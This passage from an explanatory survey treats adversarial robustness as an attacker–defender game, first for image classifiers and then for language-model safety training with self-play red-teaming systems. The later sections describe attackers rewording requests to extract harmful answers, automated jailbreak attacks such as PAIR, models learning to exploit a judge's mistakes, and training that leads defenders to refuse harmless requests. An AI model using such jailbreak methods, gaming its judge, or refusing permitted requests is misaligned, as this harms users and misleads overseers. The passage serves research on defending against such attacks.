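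Attacks should also differ in kind, since a defence can block one type of search without making the model robust. AutoAttack combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD, one that looks for a small perturbation that changes the label, and one that uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows current practice in reporting AutoAttack alongside one-step, 20-step, 100-step and margin-based attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It lists the larger TRADES network at 53.1%, compared with the 56.6% the network's developers reported in 2019.

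RobustBench also accepts results from attacks built for a particular defence, because a fixed set of attacks still misses weaknesses specific to one design, as three of its entries show.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What the additional attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component that suppresses small variations in internal features | 72.08% | 68.94% | Used an approximate gradient for the component |
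| Block based on differential equations | 71.28% | 64.20% | Reused perturbations from the network it was built on |
| Activation that keeps only the largest signals | 18.50% | 7.40% | Added restarts, including 30 of the gradient-free attack |

The first result shows that the added component makes the network less robust. The same network without it has 71.07% accuracy. The component seemed to add a point under AutoAttack, but it lowers accuracy by about two points under the attack designed for it.

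Researchers can check an attack's strength without designing a new one, because a large enough budget should reduce any model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Mądry and colleagues applied this reasoning to a result of Shaham and colleagues, who had reported 70% accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half of its range can turn every picture into the same grey square, so the 70% accuracy showed that the one-step attack was weak.

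A mathematical certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed perturbation changes the label of a given input. For one small network on RobustBench, the certificate covers 32.24% of the pictures, and 32.64% withstand AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. This precision came with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, of which the network classifies only 44.73% correctly.

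### Robust accuracy in 2026

On CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026 was 73.71%, from a network that classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Another entry reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack designed for that network reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The network of Mądry and colleagues now has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, less than two points below their 20-step result, which supports their view that projected gradient search comes close to the maximum loss for networks trained this way. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained network falls from 94.78% to 0% under attack.

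Much of the progress since 2018 has come with larger networks and more data. The leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An attacker who changes each pixel by about 3% of its range can still make the network misclassify more than a quarter of the test images.

*VanillaBench*, a comparison from July 2026, reports robust accuracy on ImageNet between 26% and 64%, depending on the network. The budget is 4/255, half of the one for CIFAR-10, so the figures for the two datasets are not directly comparable. The same networks classify between 50% and 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, but they are still substantially less accurate on these than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

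## Whether the game has an equilibrium, and who moves first

Adversarial training alternates between the two players, updating each one's choice in response to the other's. If the game has a Nash equilibrium, this process has a point where it can stop. If it has none, any model that is a best response to one attack is vulnerable to another. A defender who has to deploy a single model can still choose the one with the lowest robust objective, even without an equilibrium, but the outcome then depends on which player moves first and what the other player can see.

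### An equilibrium that disappears when attacks cost something

Suppose each input is a single number. Inputs labelled + follow a bell curve centred on 1, and inputs labelled − follow one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two labels are equally common. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0 and misclassifies 15.9% of inputs.

An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 without penalty might move all of them by 0.5 towards the other side, which raises the error to 30.9%. No other attack raises it further. The curves are now centred on 0.5 and −0.5, so the best boundary is still at 0. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues use two bell curves in the same way to show that an equilibrium can exist when perturbations carry no penalty, but they call it trivial.

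It is trivial because it depends on moving inputs that are already misclassified or too far from the boundary to flip. If each move carries even a small penalty, the attacker moves only the correctly classified inputs within 0.5 of the boundary. After this attack, the strip between 0 and 0.5 contains no + inputs and 24.2% of the − inputs (9.2% that started there and 15.0% that the attacker moved in). The strip between −0.5 and 0 is the mirror image, so the defender's best response is to swap the labels of the two strips.

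| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under the attack on the first classifier | Error under the best attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Strips swapped | 21.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% |

Swapping the strips reduces the error under the old attack from 30.9% to 6.7%, but a new attack then fools the classifier half the time.

Pinot and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general with two labels, for both the mass penalty and the norm penalty with λ between 0 and 1. The proof takes any classifier and the attacker's best response to it.

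1. Under either penalty, the attacker moves every + input near the boundary out of the + region, so a strip just inside that region no longer contains any + inputs.
2. The classifier already gets the − inputs in this strip wrong, so the attacker leaves them there. The proof assumes that every region contains some inputs of each label, so there are always some.
3. A defender's best response gives each region the label that is more common there after the attack. For this strip, that label is −.
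4. The original classifier labels the strip +, so it is not a best response to the attack.

Therefore, no classifier is a best response to the best attack against it, and the game has no equilibrium without randomisation. This argument requires a decision boundary. If + inputs outnumber − inputs everywhere, the attacker cannot change the answer of a defender who always answers +, and this answer together with no attack is an equilibrium. The game also has an equilibrium under the mass penalty if λ is above 1, because no attack is then worth making.

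Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training will never produce a perfect defence, and that an attack designed to work on any classifier is never optimal against a particular one. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which can be small. In the bell-curve example, suppose the attacker's penalty for moving an input is 0.01. An attacker who goes first and moves everything by 0.5 gets a payoff of at least 29.9%, whichever classifier the defender then picks. A defender who goes first and puts the boundary at 0 limits the attacker to 30.7%. Going first or second therefore changes the payoff by less than one percentage point.

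### What randomisation adds

A defender can also choose between classifiers at random. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which an attacker can change the ordinary classifier's decision on eight inputs. Adversarial training for one of the two classes moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. The defender can instead toss a fair coin for each input to choose between the ordinary classifier and the best response to the attack on it. Six of the old attacks then work only half the time, which prevents three errors on average, while three new attacks that also work half the time add 1.5, so the expected number of successful attacks is 6.5.

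They prove that a suitable mixture of this kind always has a lower penalised objective than the single classifier it starts from. With the mass penalty, this result requires the original classifier's probability to be above both λ and 1 − λ.

The proof relies on the attacker's costs. In the bell-curve example, suppose the defender uses the boundary at 0 with probability 0.9 and the swapped version with probability 0.1, and each moved input costs the attacker 0.2. The attacker could move + inputs from between 0.5 and 1 into the swapped strip, but this would work only 10% of the time. The expected gain of 0.1 is less than the cost of 0.2, so the attacker does not move them, and the error falls from 30.9% to 28.4%. If moves are free, the attacker moves these inputs too, and the error is 31.3%, slightly higher than the 30.9% without the mixture.

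*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) studies the game without penalising perturbations and lets both players randomise. In its example, half of the inputs lie at 0 and have label −, while a quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at 1, all with label +. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that labels everything below −0.5 as + and another that labels everything above 0.5 as +.

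Against either classifier alone, the attacker can cause an error on every input. If the defender chooses between the two with a fair coin toss, the attacker can move every + input to 0, where both classifiers output −. The attacker has to move the − inputs to either −1 or 1, and at each of these points only one classifier makes an error. The error under attack is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

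The attacker has to randomise as well. If the attacker moved every − input to 1, the defender could switch to the first classifier and reduce the error to 1/2. If the attacker tosses a coin for each − input, the error is 3/4 against both classifiers, and neither player can improve. This is an equilibrium only while the defender is limited to these two classifiers, because a third classifier that labels 0 as + and both ends as − would make no errors under this attack.

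Meunier and colleagues prove that randomisation removes the advantage of moving second in general. For a bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition,

min over mixtures of models, max over attacks of the expected loss = max over attacks, min over mixtures of models of the expected loss.

Strictly, the minima are infima, because there may be no best mixture. The proof works because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities each player chooses. An even mixture of two attacks is also an allowed attack, and its expected loss is the average of their losses. The same is true of mixtures of models. Neural networks with continuous activation functions meet the continuity condition even when the loss counts errors.

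There is always an attack that reaches the maximum. The defender can mix models to get as close as desired to the lowest expected loss, so approximate equilibria always exist. If some mixture reaches that loss exactly, there is an exact equilibrium. This happens when the defender chooses among a finite number of models, or when the set of possible parameters is closed and bounded and the loss has no upward jumps at single points as the parameters change. An error count can have such jumps, for example when a score of exactly zero counts as wrong.

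The attacker needs to randomise only when moving first. Someone attacking a deployed model usually moves second.

### An equilibrium that training fails to reach

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a game that has an equilibrium without randomisation. The defender chooses a linear classifier to minimise the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i averages μᵢ for inputs labelled + and −μᵢ for inputs labelled −. They call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its connection with the label.

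Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for + inputs and ε is 0.02. If the defender gives it a positive weight, the attacker's strongest move lowers the average to −0.01. A defender who retrains on the attacked data then gives the feature a negative weight, because low values now indicate +. The attacker responds by raising the average to 0.03, and the next model has a positive weight again. If there are enough such features and the weight penalty is large enough, this cycle never ends.

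At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero for both labels. The feature is then useless to the defender, who gives it a weight of zero. With that weight, shifting the feature doesn't affect the loss, so the attacker has no reason to choose a different shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features.

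This result is consistent with the one by Pinot and colleagues because the assumptions differ in two ways. First, the defender can only choose a linear classifier and cannot swap the labels of two strips. The hinge loss of a linear classifier is convex in its weights, and Meunier and colleagues prove that when the loss and the set of parameters are convex, the defender doesn't need to randomise to close the gap. Second, the attacker faces no penalty for changing the input. An attacker who faced a penalty for each change would not alter a feature with zero weight, so the feature's average would return to 0.01. The defender would then want to use the feature again, and this equilibrium would disappear in the same way as the one with the bell curves.

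Balcan and colleagues compared the alternating procedure with direct minimisation of the robust objective, which is possible for linear classifiers because the worst perturbation has a formula. In their synthetic data, one feature agreed with the label 70% of the time and 2,000 others were weakly informative and non-robust. The alternating procedure produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% under attack. Direct minimisation produced one with 70% accuracy in both cases.

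They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with a budget of 64/255. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with direct minimisation and about 20% with the alternating procedure. In each round, the defender took five gradient steps before the attacker replied. With one step per round, the two methods had similar accuracy, but the alternating procedure's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with two steps and almost 20 with three. The usual training loop for neural networks takes one step per attack, whereas the theorem describes a defender who fully retrains each time, so it is mainly a reason not to fit the model too closely to each batch of attacked inputs.

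In 2026, Xu, Li and colleagues offered a different explanation for non-convergence in *AT-Field*. The players in their game are training inputs in different batches, and each player's objective is to lower its own batch's loss through the choice of parameters. They argue that if two inputs have similar internal features but different labels, an update that lowers the loss for one raises it for the other, so training cycles instead of converging. Perturbed inputs are more likely to cause this conflict, since the attacker makes them resemble another class.

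Such a conflict does not by itself prevent convergence. Suppose two batches have the losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². Between −1 and 1, every change that lowers one loss raises the other, and the average loss is lowest at θ = 0. If training alternates between the batches with a learning rate of 0.1, θ ends up switching between about 0.11 and −0.11. With a learning rate of 0.01, it stays closer to the minimum, switching between about 0.01 and −0.01.

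Their method finds the most similar unaltered training input for each perturbed one and adds the unaltered input's loss to the same update with a weight of 0.1. Compared with the training method it extends, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.25% to 83.07% on unaltered pictures and from 48.33% to 48.58% under AutoAttack. These gains are too small to show that conflict between batches is what limits adversarial training.

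### Solving the three-model game

The earlier example with models A, B and C has a mixed equilibrium when both players move at the same time. Suppose the defender uses A with probability p and C otherwise. After paying for the perturbation, the attacker expects

0.25p + 0.47(1 − p) from the small perturbation and 0.40p + 0.05(1 − p) from the large one.

These are equal at p = 14/19, or about 0.74. If the attacker uses the small perturbation with probability q and the large one otherwise, the defender's expected loss is

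0.30q + 0.90(1 − q) with A and 0.52q + 0.55(1 − q) with C.

The defender's expected losses with these two models both equal 0.532 when q = 35/57 (about 0.61), so the attacker uses the large perturbation with probability 22/57. Model B would give a higher expected loss, 0.539, so the defender does not use it. Leaving the input alone would give the attacker only 0.153.

The corresponding zero-sum game has a value of 0.308, which is the attacker's payoff. The defender's loss is 0.532. The difference of 0.224 is the attacker's average penalty for perturbations, so a defender who used the value of the game to forecast the loss would underestimate it.

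If the defender openly commits to B, its loss is only 0.50, so moving first is an advantage in this general-sum game. The defender can do better still by choosing at random, announcing the probabilities and keeping only the draw secret. With a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.316 from the small perturbation and 0.295 from the large one, so the attacker chooses the small one and the defender's loss is 0.366.

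This strategy leaves little room for error. If the chance of A is 75%, the large perturbation becomes the attacker's best response and the loss jumps to 0.81. The same happens at 70% if the large perturbation costs 0.03 less than the defender believed. Committing to B is much less sensitive to that cost.

### Random mixtures of neural networks

Pinot and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10 with two networks. They trained the first with ordinary adversarial training and the second on pictures perturbed to fool the first. For each input, the defender used the second network with probability 0.2 and the first otherwise. Under a 100-step gradient attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255, this mixture had 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered pictures, the mixture had 80% accuracy and the single network had 83%.

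Their attack used both networks and the probability of choosing each, and followed the gradient of the networks' average output. Doubling the number of steps did not make it stronger, and a large enough perturbation budget reduced accuracy to zero. The attack passed these checks, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that it was too weak. An attack on the average output can choose a perturbation that is a compromise between the two networks and does not fool either of them.

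Suppose the defender picks one of two classifiers with equal probability. A perturbation fools the first if its first coordinate is above 0.9, and the second if its second coordinate is above 0.9. Its Euclidean norm can be at most 1, so it cannot fool both. The attacker can use (1, 0) and succeed half the time. If each classifier's margin is 0.9 minus the coordinate, this perturbation gives an average logistic loss of 0.54. The perturbation (0.71, 0.71) gives a higher average loss of 0.60 but fools neither classifier. A better search for the highest average loss would make the attack worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw this in practice when they added random restarts to the old attack and the accuracy of one mixture rose from 61.1% to 63.0%.

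Their own attack, ARC, considers the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each network, it adds a step towards the nearest decision boundary and keeps the result only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for linear two-label classifiers that are all correct on an input, ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them whenever such a perturbation exists.

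They trained new mixtures with the method of Pinot and colleagues and tested them against both attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Single network | Mixture, old attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
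| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Every mixture did worse than the single network once the attack was strong enough. Across the probabilities tested, accuracy under ARC was highest when the adversarially trained network was used every time. The theorem by Pinot and colleagues still holds, but it concerns an attacker who is penalized for perturbations, and none of these tests penalizes perturbations within the budget.

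The next question was whether any mixture could help against such an attacker. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an exact condition for two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack, and let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation. Mixing reduces the error under attack exactly when

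s > |η₁ − η₂|,

and the best mixture is then a fair coin toss, with an error of (η₁ + η₂ − s)/2.

Suppose the defender uses the first classifier with probability α. On the share s of inputs, the attacker targets the more probable classifier and succeeds with probability α or 1 − α, whichever is larger. On all other inputs, the error changes linearly with α. The total error therefore has a single kink, at α = 1/2, and its minimum is either there or at α = 0 or α = 1. If both classifiers have an error of 50% and s is 10%, choosing between them with equal probability reduces the error to 45%.

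The original mixture probably did not meet this condition. Its second network had almost no resistance to attack, so its error was close to 100%, while the ResNet-20 in the first row of the table had an error of about 54%. Mixing them would help only if s exceeded about 46%, which would require nearly every successful attack on the first network to be incompatible with every attack on the second. This is unlikely because perturbations often transfer between networks. Also, probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1 could never be the only best choice.

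Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained mixtures in which every network has some resistance to attack even on its own. Each new network trains on images perturbed to fool the whole mixture, including itself. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 under the ARC attack.

| Defence | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Networks run per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 81.0% | 48.7% | 1 |
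| Random choice among four networks trained separately | 81.0% | 51.4% | 1 |
| Random choice among four networks trained with their method | 83.5% | 52.1% | 1 |
| Average of four networks trained for averaging | 85.1% | 52.2% | 4 |

Randomisation helps here, by 3.4 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from having four separately trained networks, and averaging four networks gives about the same robustness as choosing one at random. The main advantage of choosing at random is that the defender runs only one network per picture, though they must still train and store all four. Meunier and colleagues also found a gain of a little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10, but considered their experiments too computationally demanding to support precise conclusions.

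These figures are all for a single attempt per picture. If the defender picks a network at random for each attempt and the attacker can resubmit the same picture, a perturbation that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A random defence therefore also needs a limit on repeated attempts.

### Whether to reveal that a model is defended

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ask whether a defender should reveal that its model is defended, for instance by adversarial training, when the attacker has to prepare perturbations on a substitute model. The defender chooses whether to deploy a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses between a defended and an undefended substitute. The players move simultaneously if the defender keeps its choice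 secret, but the defender becomes the leader if it announces that choice.

They ran nine attacks with 181 models and found that attackers do better when the substitute and the target are both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks prepared on undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by an average of 49.2 percentage points more than those prepared on the most effective defended substitute. Against defended models, attacks prepared on even the least effective defended substitute lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than those prepared on undefended ones. On ImageNet, the two differences were 25.1 and 1.7 points. Earlier evaluations used only undefended substitutes, and so underestimated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

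Fenaux and colleagues compare the expected outcomes with and without an announcement and conclude that revealing only whether a model is defended can sometimes harm its security. The invented accuracies below, with gaps similar to those measured on CIFAR-10, show how this can happen.

| | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended model** | 35% | 84% |
| **Defended model** | 85% | 80% |

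A defender who announces a defended model gets 80% accuracy, because the attacker prepares on a defended substitute. A defender who secretly deploys a defended model with probability 0.91 and an undefended one otherwise gets 80.4%, whichever substitute the attacker uses. Secrecy helps little in this example because undefended models are only slightly more accurate than defended ones against attacks prepared on a defended substitute. It wouldn't help at all if defended models were more accurate against both substitutes, since the defender would then always deploy one and the attacker would know it.

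The defender has to keep the outcome of the draw secret, but not the probabilities. Fenaux and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum, and in such a game an attacker who knows the probabilities can do no better than one who doesn't. A company could therefore publish the fact that it defends 91% of its models and lose no accuracy, as long as it did not reveal which ones.

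## Setting up the game for language models

When the defender is a language model, the input x is a written request and the output is a written reply. The attacker rewords the request so that the model gives a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse to give. Researchers train these models much as they train image classifiers, repeatedly recomputing the attacks against the current model, but they have to replace most parts of the game.

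### Prompts, replies and a judge

The attacker starts from a seed request x with a known label y, "harmful" or "harmless", and may send any prompt x′ that keeps the seed's intent. Another model checks whether the intent is the same. This rule replaces the norm ball, which doesn't suit text because changing one word can reverse a request and changing every word can leave its meaning intact. Some designs also penalise the attacker, as λc(δ) does, for text that an ordinary language model would be unlikely to write.

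Words cannot change by small steps along a gradient, so the attacker is usually a language model too. It writes prompts, receives a reward for each, and through reinforcement learning becomes more likely to write prompts like those with high rewards.

The attacker invents new prompts, so there is no list of correct replies to compare against. Instead, another language model, called the judge, reads each reply and labels or scores it. This output replaces the loss, and either player can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

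A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful reply but is useless. The defender's payoff therefore usually includes a penalty for refusing harmless requests, like the bank's cost for blocking genuine transactions. In several designs, the attacker also rewords harmless requests to provoke such refusals.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both roles under different instructions. As attacker it turns a seed into a prompt, and as defender it sees only that prompt and replies. In each role, it first reasons in text hidden from the other role. WildGuard, a safety classifier, then labels the prompt and the reply each as harmful or harmless, and labels whether the reply is a refusal.

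The defender's reward has one term for harm and one for refusals, and the attacker receives the negative of their sum. The table uses weights of 1 and 0.5, which *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses for the same two terms.

| Prompt | Reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
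| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Both roles also earn a reward for keeping their reasoning and answer in the required format. The attacker earns another reward if the rewritten prompt has the same label as its seed. This keeps some of the rewritten prompts harmless, so refusing every prompt is not a good strategy for the defender.

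Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. They assume that an unsafe reply earns −1 and a safe one, including a refusal, earns at least 0.

1. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe reply. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1.
2. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium reward is also −1.
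3. A defender who refused everything would earn at least 0 and would therefore gain by deviating, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The assumption about refusals limits the penalty the defender can receive for them. With the weights in the table, refusing a harmless prompt still earns 0.5. If the refusal term had a weight of 2, the same refusal would earn −1 and a harmful answer to that prompt would earn +1, so a positive reward would no longer mean a safe reply. The theorem also assumes that the judge's labels are correct and that the attacker can send any prompt. As Liu and colleagues say, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one.

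They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful. The table shows an ablation on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. The first two columns show results on disguised prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, and the last shows the win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation.

| Training | Harmful prompts that succeed | Harmless prompts answered | Conversation |
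|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and conversation examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and conversation examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Training against a changing attacker made the model harder to fool than training on fixed attacks did. But the reward does not measure conversation quality, which fell sharply until Liu and colleagues added examples of ordinary conversation. Adding these examples reduced robustness by ten percentage points. Robustness improved less against attacks spread over several messages, whose success rate fell from 76% to 66%.

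The attacker also benefited from a changing opponent. When it trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

WildGuard trained the models and scored several of the tests, so the models might have learned to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different judge. This model did slightly better on most of the safety tests, including those that WildGuard scored, which makes that possibility less likely.

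### Two rewards that add up to one

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model as both attacker and defender. A judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The attacker receives (score − 1)/4 and the defender (5 − score)/4, so a score of 4 gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant.

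The written objective is to maximise the defender's reward plus w times the attacker's. Since the attacker's reward is 1 − r, where r is the defender's, the sum is

w(1 − r) + r = w + (1 − w)r.

If w = 1, every model has the same total reward. If w is smaller, the best model defends perfectly but need not attack well. Self-play can therefore work only if the reward for each role trains the model only on the text it wrote in that role. Liu and colleagues likewise normalise rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for a single model to learn from opposite signals.

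Neither reward penalises over-refusal, and all 5,000 training goals are harmful, so a defender that refuses everything gets the highest possible reward. The trained Qwen2.5-7B refused 25.3% of harmless requests on an over-refusal benchmark, while four other defences refused between 29.6% and 36.2%. Without a figure for the undefended model, it is unclear how many refusals the training added. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

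The success rate of PAIR, a widely used automated attack, fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. Part of the drop came from repeatedly training the model on a store of past failures. Without the store, PAIR succeeded 5.5% of the time.

### The case against opposite rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker's and defender's aims are not opposite. Their defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject. Gibberish fails at both tasks. If the attacker gained whatever the defender lost, it could therefore succeed by confusing the model into producing gibberish, which is easier than obtaining a harmful answer, and the defender would train against the wrong threat.

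The AdvGame system swaps the two criteria, so the attacker's goal is for the defender to comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones. The invented scores below are for a harmful request.

| Reply | Defender's reward | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero-sum attacker is indifferent between the last two replies, while the AdvGame attacker prefers the harmful answer. This argument applies when the defender's reward measures only the quality of the deflection. It is weaker against Self-RedTeam, whose judge would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. The defender would then get 0.5 for gibberish on a harmful prompt and −1.5 for a harmful answer, so the attacker would still prefer the harmful answer. The greater risk in Self-RedTeam is that the defender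 would get 1.5 for answering a harmless prompt with gibberish.

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, because Paulus and colleagues consider a model that can write harmful attacks unsafe to use as the defender. Each training step works as follows.

1. The attacker writes two prompts for a seed, and a judge checks whether each keeps the seed's meaning.
2. The defender writes two replies to each faithful prompt, without seeing the seed or its label.
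3. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, preferring deflection for harmful seeds and compliance for harmless ones.
4. The judge compares the two prompts by their winning replies, with the criterion reversed. If only one prompt is faithful, it wins.
5. Each player becomes more likely to write its winning text and less likely to write its losing text, relative to a reference model.

The judge compares two texts because language models are better at comparing texts than at scoring them accurately. Running averages of both models' weights generate the prompts and replies, which makes training more stable.

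The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, prepared attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, prepared attacks | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| PAIR, run against each model | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Attack that produces unreadable text | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
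| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame trains on readable attacks and makes models much more robust to them, and the models answer slightly fewer harmless requests. But a Llama model trained with AdvGame answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 98.8% for the original model.

The ablations suggest that the swapped rewards account for only part of the gain.

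| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Scores and a different learning algorithm (GRPO) | 14.9% | 22.3% |

The last version is closest to Self-RedTeam, but keeps the swapped rewards and the separate models. It improves on Self-RedTeam by only 1.9 percentage points on HarmBench, but by 18.8 on WildJailbreak. In the full version, comparing replies in pairs and averaging the weights matter more than whether the attacker keeps improving. No ablation changes the attacker's reward from swapped to opposite while keeping everything else the same, so none directly tests the argument about gibberish.

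Paulus and colleagues also argue that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, because the game penalizes each player for moving away from its reference model. In the proof, they derive the defender's best reply to each prompt separately, as if the defender knew the seed, but in the game the defender sees only the prompt. If the same prompt can come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each kind of seed, and the proof no longer applies as it stands.

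### A guarantee for every reply

MAGIC also trains two separate models. Wen and colleagues treat each exchange as a sequential game, in which the attacker sends a prompt and the defender replies after seeing it. They aim for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's reply to be a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

The safety guarantee follows from the defender's reward. If a refusal earns at least 0, the best reply to any prompt also earns at least 0. A defender who chooses at random among replies can give positive probability only to the best ones, since any other would lower the average reward. Every reply the defender might give therefore earns at least 0 and is safe. The proof does not use the attacker's reward, so the guarantee does not require a zero-sum game.

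Wen and colleagues point out that when replies are random, the theorem of Liu and colleagues ensures only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0 in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt for which the defender's best reply earns 0.5. For a second prompt, the defender gives a harmful reply worth −1 a quarter of the time and a safe reply worth 1 otherwise, which also averages 0.5. The attacker has no reason to switch to the second prompt, and the defender has no reason to improve replies to a prompt the attacker never sends. This is a Nash equilibrium with a 25% chance of harm on the second prompt, but it is not subgame perfect.

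The two designs differ in how much the equilibrium requires of the defender on prompts that the attacker does not use. The order of moves is the same in both, since Self-RedTeam's defender also sees the prompt before replying.

In practice, the average guarantee would hold only if the attacker finds the defender's weakest prompt and the operator can tolerate occasional harmful replies, even when attackers resend the same prompt many times. The guarantee for each reply would require the defender to find a best reply to every prompt, but it trains only on the prompts its attacker writes. Harmful replies would also need a probability of exactly zero. The softmax gives every possible next word a nonzero probability, so ordinary sampling can make harmful replies rare but not impossible.

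AdvGame's penalty makes this limit explicit. At the optimum, the odds of a safe reply over a harmful one are the reference model's odds multiplied by (q/(1 − q))^(1/β), where q is the probability that the judge prefers the safe reply and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 3.5 billion if the judge usually recognises the harmful reply (q = 0.9), so harmful replies become extremely rare. If the judge can barely tell the two replies apart (q = 0.55), the factor is only 7.4 and harmful replies remain fairly common.

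MAGIC approximates its equilibrium by alternating between training the attacker and the defender every 15 steps. The attacker first learns from prepared examples, because a safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. The table shows an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B with disguised WildJailbreak prompts.

| Training | Harmful prompts that succeed | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
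| Undisguised requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Game, attacker without prepared examples | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

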